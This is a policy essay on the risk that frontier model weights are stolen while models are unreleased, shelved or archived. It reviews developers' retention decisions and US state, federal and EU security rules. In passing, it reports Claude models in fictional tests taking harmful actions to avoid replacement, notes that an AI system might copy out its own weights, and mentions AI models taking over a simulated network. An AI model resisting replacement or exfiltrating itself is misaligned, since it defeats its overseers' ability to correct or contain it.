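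Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while still training it. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a model with nearly two trillion weights, or about 4 terabytes. Meta published the weights of two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, but not Behemoth's. By then it had already trained Maverick partly to match Behemoth's predictions, so some of Behemoth's ability is in a model that anyone can download. For most of the data, Meta could reuse predictions that Behemoth was making in its own training, and it ran Behemoth separately on the rest.

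By July 2025 Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance, according to a New York Times report relayed by Analytics India Magazine. Teams stopped testing it after Meta set up a new superintelligence laboratory, where senior staff discussed developing a closed model instead. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch, "We haven't released everything we've developed historically" (quoted in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*). In August 2026 the technology writer Siegler noted that nobody had seen Behemoth "in the wild". Meta has apparently never said whether it kept or deleted the weights. It is equally unclear what happened to Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic never released, according to The Decoder.

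### Retirement and Anthropic's promise to keep weights

Developers also withdraw models that once had many users. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing a withdrawn model's files costs far less, so developers have little financial reason to delete them.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments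 for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic gave four reasons for worrying about retirement:

- In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement, and had no other recourse, took harmful actions to avoid it. Anthropic hopes that models will object less if retirement is reversible.
- Some users find a particular old model especially useful or compelling.
- Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
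- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects, which Anthropic called its most speculative reason.

The promise gives a thief much more time. If the risk of theft from storage is 2 per cent a year, as in the earlier example, the cumulative risk is about 6 per cent over three years and 33 per cent over 20. Anthropic did not say who would get the files if the company closed. It can still delete checkpoints, abandoned variants and models that staff hardly used, which would remove many of the copies that are easiest to overlook.

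In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom argues on security grounds that Anthropic should not have promised to keep its models' weights. People might discover, some time after release, that a Claude model is extremely dangerous in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. This is plausible because people have kept finding new abilities in models for months after deployment. Anthropic would then need to shut the model down quickly, and if the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights could be reckless, because somebody might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. Haggstrom also rejects Anthropic's first reason for the promise, because he thinks a company should never deploy an AI system that it has to avoid provoking.

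An exception for dangerous models would answer most of this objection. Anthropic's October 2024 policy included deletion as a last resort for a model the company could not protect, but the preservation promise has no such exception. One of Haggstrom's readers proposed keeping a dangerous model in an isolated offline facility, where safety researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date.

Offline storage would suit ordinary retired models as well, since no customer is waiting for their answers. If it cut the risk of theft from 2 per cent a year to 0.2, the chance over 20 years would fall from 33 to about 4 per cent. Storing the models offline would still keep the promise. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again, and it could retrieve the files when it was ready to do so.

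### Three ways the risk can end

The risk of theft ends when the developer deletes every copy, when it publishes the weights, or when they are no longer worth stealing.

To prevent forgotten backups from undermining deletion, a developer can encrypt every copy of a model from the start and keep the keys on a few secure devices. Destroying the keys then makes all the encrypted copies useless at once. OpenAI could do this with its prototype. The method does not affect copies that someone has decrypted and saved elsewhere, and outsiders would find it hard to verify that no key survives.

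Meta ended the risk of theft for Scout and Maverick by publishing their weights. But publishing a dangerous model may do more harm than having it stolen, because a foreign intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself.

Weights lose their value when a thief can get an equally good model for free. This costs the developer nothing, but the developer has little control over when it happens. Behemoth has probably reached that point. Meta compared it with GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025, and free models are now much better than both. Old weights could still regain some value if cheaper chips allow more people to run them or better training methods bring out abilities the developer never found.

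### Why stolen weights may be worth little

A sceptic can agree that withheld models are still on disk but doubt that many are worth a serious effort to steal. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. At that pace, a free model would match one stolen on its release day after about four months. Preparing the theft might take longer. The state operations that RAND's SL4 is meant to withstand can occupy 100 specialists for a year, and the developer might have replaced the target model by then.

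A thief may also struggle to make money from the files. Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could profitably sell public access to a stolen model, because OpenAI has more chips and lower costs. If the model was unreleased, he expects its developer would release its own best model and undercut the thief. A developer can also train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then use the passphrase to recognise a stolen copy offered to the public. The thief could instead sell the weights privately to another state. Banerjee suggests a price of $100 million or more, but isn't sure anyone would pay it when open models are nearly as capable.

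A thief who wants to build better models also needs enough chips, which stolen weights don't provide. Transformer reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. He expected Huawei's capacity to remain too low for at least three years.

The weights also contain little of the know-how needed to make the next model. According to Banerjee, they reveal the architecture but not much else, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents describing its methods. He adds that a thief who can reach the weights has probably stolen many of those methods too, so the lack of know-how in the weights matters most when the thief gets only the files. A rival laboratory that mainly wants the skills of a leading model can collect that model's answers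 through fraudulent accounts, which is easier than breaking into a data centre.

This is a good argument against worrying equally about every model. Someone who wants help with fraud can already download a free model, remove its refusals and get most of what a stolen one would provide. The argument is much less convincing for the few uses where the newest models can do something that free ones cannot.

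### When a few months' lead matters

The four-month estimate is for general ability, and Epoch's October estimate for cyber ability was six to seven months. Such comparisons usually start from the release date, but a thief may get in earlier. If free models lagged four months behind GPT-4's release, someone who had stolen it at the start of OpenAI's six months of internal use would have had a ten-month lead over them.

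The lag between free models and the best closed ones could also grow. Free models stay close behind only while capable developers choose to publish them, and the discussions at Meta show that a company can reconsider. Better defences against distillation could slow some of those developers too. If developers stopped publishing models with a particular dangerous ability, a stolen model with that ability would keep its value for much longer.

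A short lead is most obviously useful for cyberattacks. Semafor reported that OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. An attacker with the weights could search for the same flaws during the same weeks, without filters or monitoring, and exploit them before anyone fixed them. The attacker could also keep access to the victims' networks long after free models had caught up.

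A thief could also use a stolen model to speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes this research five times as fast. Four months at that speed would produce as much progress as 20 ordinary months, which might allow a lagging country to overtake the leader. But researchers need computing power for experiments, and Transformer reported that OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. A thief in DeepSeek's position would therefore probably speed up its research by much less than a factor of five, so the sceptics' point about chips is strong here.

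A shortage of chips is a weaker obstacle when the thief only wants to run the model, because the stolen file already contains the result of training. If one copy needed 32 chips, 16,000 chips could run 500 copies. That would be too few for a popular public service but plenty for a team of government hackers or weapons researchers. A shortage might even give a laboratory more reason to steal, since it could not train an equally good model itself.

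A thief could also remove the model's refusals and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. Anyone can do the same with a free model, so the theft adds danger only while the stolen model is better at these tasks than free models. But a lead of half a year may be long enough for a group to make a biological weapon with the stolen model's help.

### Expected loss over time

If *h* is again the hazard rate and *V* is the harm that would follow from a theft at a given time, the expected loss is roughly

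*L* ≈ Σ *h* × *V* × (length of period),

with periods short enough that *h* and *V* hardly change within them. An exact calculation would also multiply each term by the chance that nobody had already stolen the model, but this makes little difference when the total risk is small.

The table below applies the earlier illustrative theft rates to a model that its developer uses internally for three months, offers for a year and then stores for two years. It sets the harm from stealing the complete model before release at 100. Stealing a checkpoint from the last month of training also counts as 100, and stealing an earlier one counts as zero.

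| Harm from a theft after release | Loss before release | During release | In storage | Total | Share before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 12% |
| Halves every year | 1.8 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 18% |
| Falls steadily to zero in four months | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0 | 3.5 | 52% |

If the sceptics are right about the four months, the expected loss is less than a quarter of what it would be if the weights kept their value. But about half of that loss comes before release, compared with an eighth if the value never falls. Early security is therefore a larger part of the solution when value falls quickly, even though weight theft is a smaller problem overall. The exact share assumes that the value starts to fall only at release. If competitors were already catching up during internal use, the loss before release would be smaller too.

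Anthropic's promise also looks less risky under the formula than it does from the 33 per cent figure alone. If the harm from a theft halves every year, storing a model forever adds less to the expected loss than storing it for 18 months would if the harm stayed constant. Haggstrom's scenario is an exception, because *V* would rise suddenly when somebody discovered the dangerous ability.

Most of the disagreement is about *V*, and better measurements could narrow it. Researchers could estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyberattacks, biology and AI research separately, measured from each closed model's first internal use. They could also give a competent team the weights of an unfamiliar large model, without the developer's software, and time how long it takes them to get it working. Developers could publish how much their models speed up research with different amounts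 of computing power.

Suppose free models caught up in every dangerous area within four months of a model's first internal use, and thieves needed two of those months to get a stolen copy running. The sceptics would then be right about nearly all thieves, except those who could do serious damage in the remaining two months. If free models took a year or more to catch up in even one of these areas, that would be a strong reason to guard models with that ability from the last stages of training, whether or not anyone planned to release them.

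## Where laws and public commitments attach the duty to protect weights

Whether a developer has a legal duty to guard a model it has shelved or retired depends on the exact wording of each law. Some rules apply once a company begins training, some once it holds weights it has not published, and some once it offers the model to customers. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had adopted rules that can apply to a model before release, but these rules are much less specific about how well the developer must protect it.

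### The 2023 commitments and California's vetoed bill

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to invest in safeguards against cyberattacks and insiders "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", to limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. These promises applied as soon as the weights existed, but only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The standard was the protection each company gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protected those poorly could do the same with its weights, and no outside body was responsible for checking.

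A larger group of companies repeated the wording at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had applied from an earlier stage, when training was still being planned. It required companies to tell the federal government about upcoming training runs for the largest models and how they would protect those runs, and later to report who held the weights and how they secured them. The order did not require any particular level of security, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

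California's SB 1047 is the only instrument discussed here that would have required working defences before the first checkpoint. A developer would have needed reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers, before starting to train a covered model. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train.

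A California State Assembly analysis describes the purpose of SB 1047 as preventing catastrophic harms from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. That objection is reasonable for harm done by a product but weak for theft, because a thief can use a stolen model in settings its developer never chose.

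### California's SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom approved a milder law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This includes a company that has started a run intending to use that much, so the law can apply from the first day of training.

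The duty to address weight security applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers ten required subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This clause does not depend on a release date, whereas the law's transparency report is due only when the developer deploys a model, meaning it makes the model available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation.

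Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53, which he sponsored, codifies the companies' voluntary commitments. The word "unreleased" appears in both, and it could cover all weights the developer has not published, including those behind a public chatbot, or only the weights of models no customer has used. The broader reading fits the purpose of the clause better, because under the narrower one the clause would stop protecting a model on the day it went on sale, just as the number of copies increased.

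The start of the duty is also slightly unclear. A company becomes a frontier developer when training starts, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, a checkpoint is not a frontier model until the run passes that threshold. A 90-day run that uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate would pass it on day 18. This gap matters little for theft, because checkpoints from the first weeks are seldom worth stealing and a company is unlikely to change its security when the run passes the threshold.

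#### Internal use and theft reports

SB 53 also requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use and to explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively internally. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

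The law defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The risk that somebody could steal an archived model and use it to make a weapon may therefore count. But the quarterly summaries concern internal use, so a developer could probably leave out a model it stores but no longer runs.

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration (copying them out of the company), counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody was hurt as a result, the developer would not have to report it under this clause. SB 53 will therefore add little to the sparse public record of thefts, even if companies comply fully.

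A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a company that builds a model for a federal agency might have fewer duties under California law than one that builds the same model for itself.

### How New York moved the start and dropped the standard

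New York's legislature first passed a stricter law. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, required a large developer to put a written safety and security protocol into effect before deploying a frontier model. It counted the developer's own use as deployment, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance, so the duty would have started at internal use, before any customer had access.

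The protocol had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, including by sophisticated attackers. This standard was loose, but a court could still have found a company's defences inadequate. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

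Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment, introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), replaced the original text with wording very close to SB 53. The duty to protect weights no longer depends on the developer using the model, so it starts earlier. But the amendment removed the requirement that the protections appropriately reduce the risk, and developers must report a theft only if it causes death or injury, as under SB 53.

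New York's law still differs from California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, the state must approve any alternative schedule for internal-use reports, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The larger difference is the regulator, the Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the department has broad rulemaking power and has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The department may be the state body best placed to make the weights clause more demanding.

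### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same weights clause as California's law, and large developers must comply with it from 1 January 2028. Lawmakers passed the act as SB 315 in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July.

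From the same date, they must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid copying, so an audit need not create another opportunity for theft. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

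One duty starts much earlier, with development itself. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists only the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, so a developer could file it truthfully while keeping its checkpoints on an unprotected server. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year.

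### The EU's market trigger and its lifecycle code

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A company becomes a provider when it places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The Act generally does not cover research and development before that point.

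The Act's preamble exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also calls for the relevant duties to always apply to models with systemic risk. These passages are hard to reconcile for a powerful model that a company uses only to speed up its own research.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to protect models throughout "the entire model lifecycle", and lets them strengthen protection in stages as a model becomes more capable. Signatories have to name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, but the commitment leaves much of the detail to the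 company.

Signatories must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The chapter also exempts a model less capable than one anyone can download. A signatory's duty therefore ends in nearly the same circumstances as the risk of theft, which is not true under any American law discussed here. Signatories also agree to report the exfiltration of weights to the EU's AI Office within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

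The EU AI Act can affect how companies protect weights during training, but mainly for models that eventually go on sale. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe has good reason to follow the code of practice from the beginning of training, because it will have to account for its security later. If it cancels the release, it is unclear whether the Act still applies to the model, even though the company still has the weights.

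### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, on 23 July 2026, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

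The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of SB 53 but differs in three ways that matter for theft. It replaces "unreleased" with "nonpublic" weights, which clearly includes a model that customers can query but not download. It makes any unauthorised access to the weights reportable within 72 hours, even if no one is hurt. It also directs a new Commerce Department official to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, including for weight security, within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year. The bill leaves the content of those requirements to the official.

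The bill would require large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, to have an annual audit of whether they follow their frameworks. Very large developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation describes the audit as certifying compliance and the verification as vetting adequacy. The verifier would report at least every six months and consider internal use as well as release.

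The benchmark for adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is quite different from a security standard. A verifier could accept weak protection for a very useful model, and two verifiers could easily disagree about the same company.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a limit of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the Secretary could renew on a fresh finding. The list of activities the Secretary could suspend omits storage, although the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes it. Such an order could stop a company from running a model but would not clearly require it to move, encrypt or delete the files.

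The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Transformer reported that several analysts had noticed a gap, because the state laws would lose force before the federal system was in place. Companies would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so for up to 12 months no American statute might require a large developer to address weight security. Congress could fix this by delaying the override until the federal duties begin.

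### The September 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could count weight security among its internal controls, but the reported terms don't specify when that security should begin or how strong it should be. The accord is vaguer about weights than the 2023 promise, which mentioned them explicitly. Unlike the earlier commitments, it includes an outside auditor.

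| Instrument | When the duty starts | What the developer must protect | Required level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Once weights exist | Proprietary and unreleased weights | That of the company's own best trade secrets | No outside body |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Before training | The model and derivatives under the developer's control | Reasonable, including against sophisticated attackers | Outside auditors, attorney general |
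| SB 53, California | Once a large developer has frontier weights | Unreleased weights | Whatever the company's framework promises | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | As in California | Unreleased weights | As in California, unless the regulator adds rules | Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2028) | As in California | Unreleased weights | As in California | Yearly independent auditor, attorney general |
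| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | On market placement; for signatories, across the lifecycle | The model and its physical infrastructure | "Adequate"; signatories must plan for insiders and non-state outsiders | EU AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Once a large developer has frontier weights | Nonpublic weights | Minimum requirements set by regulation | Auditors, licensed verifiers for the largest, Commerce Department |
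| White House accord, 2026 | None reported | Nothing specific to weights reported | None reported | External auditor |

### Disclosure without a minimum standard

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and finds that nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting weights. But Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that "nothing" in the state laws requires companies' safety practices "to meet any minimum bar for quality". A company could comply by publishing and following a framework that protects its weights with passwords and yearly staff training.

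The state laws make a company's own promises binding. If a company's framework requires two people to approve any access to the weights, and the company lets one engineer copy them alone, a state can seek a penalty. But this gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment is easier to break, and to prove broken, than a promise to use "appropriate controls". Illinois' auditors will check whether a company follows its plan, but they do not have to judge whether the plan is any good.

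Officials have limited means to press for more. According to Transformer, a single AI science adviser reviews the internal-use summaries in California and cannot make a company change anything. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required these reports to be published, but lawmakers dropped the requirement after companies opposed it. Some secrecy about weight security is justified because a detailed public account of a company's defences would help thieves, but redactions also prevent outsiders from judging how strong those defences are.

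#### Whether a fixed standard would age too quickly

The usual reply is that lawmakers cannot write a technical standard that stays useful. The California State Assembly analysis quotes a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. Security changes especially fast, so a list of controls that looked adequate in 2024 might not stop the AI models that took over UK AISI's simulated research network in 2026 for a few hundred dollars. A company might also spend its budget on outdated controls when newer defences would protect the weights better.

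This is a good argument against writing particular controls into a statute, but a weaker one against setting any minimum, because a law can name the attackers a developer must be able to stop and let the developer choose the defences. The required protection then rises as those attackers get better tools. RAND's levels work this way, and the EU code does so more loosely. A regulator can also update a minimum every year, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

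Lawmakers already accept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though it is becoming outdated. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above it will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. To address this, SB 53 has a state department recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. The same procedure could keep a minimum security standard up to date.

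For the largest training runs, SL3 seems a more defensible starting point than SL5 for a legal minimum on weight security, with a regulator able to raise it. RAND has already published controls for SL3, and an auditor could test them. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below that level, so the minimum would require some work from them and probably more from their competitors. It would not stop a determined state, but a minimum of SL5 might be impossible to meet.

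Even the current disclosure duties may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a Trump executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome" national standard. If a company builds its security only to comply with state laws, the requirement could disappear before the work is finished.

### What a model that is never released would owe

Suppose a company has $2 billion in annual revenue and already sells AI models throughout the United States and Europe. In 2028 it trains a new model in Texas with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, uses it only for research, and archives it a year later.

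California's law would require the company's framework to cover these weights from the time the model passed the threshold, including after they were archived. The company would send summaries of its internal-use assessments while staff used the model, but it would never have to publish a transparency report. Illinois' law would add a yearly audit of whether the company followed its framework. The company has to keep the audit report only for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years", which is hard to apply to a model it never deployed.

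New York's RAISE Act might not apply to the model, because it covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and this one stayed in Texas. The company would probably have no obligations for the model under the EU's AI Act, unless its internal use was essential to a product sold there or affected people's rights. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report any theft of the weights within 72 hours. It would also have to meet the federal minimum for protecting them if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. SB 1047 would have required the company to protect the weights before training began.

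By contrast, a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue and no large affiliate does not count as a large frontier developer in any of the three states, so it has no legal duty there to produce a framework or describe how it protects its weights. The EU Act does not apply to it because it has placed nothing on the market. Even the FRONTIER Act would require it only to report a theft, because the bill counts a developer as large only if it has $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in spending. Dropping the revenue condition would bring such a laboratory under the bill's security requirements.
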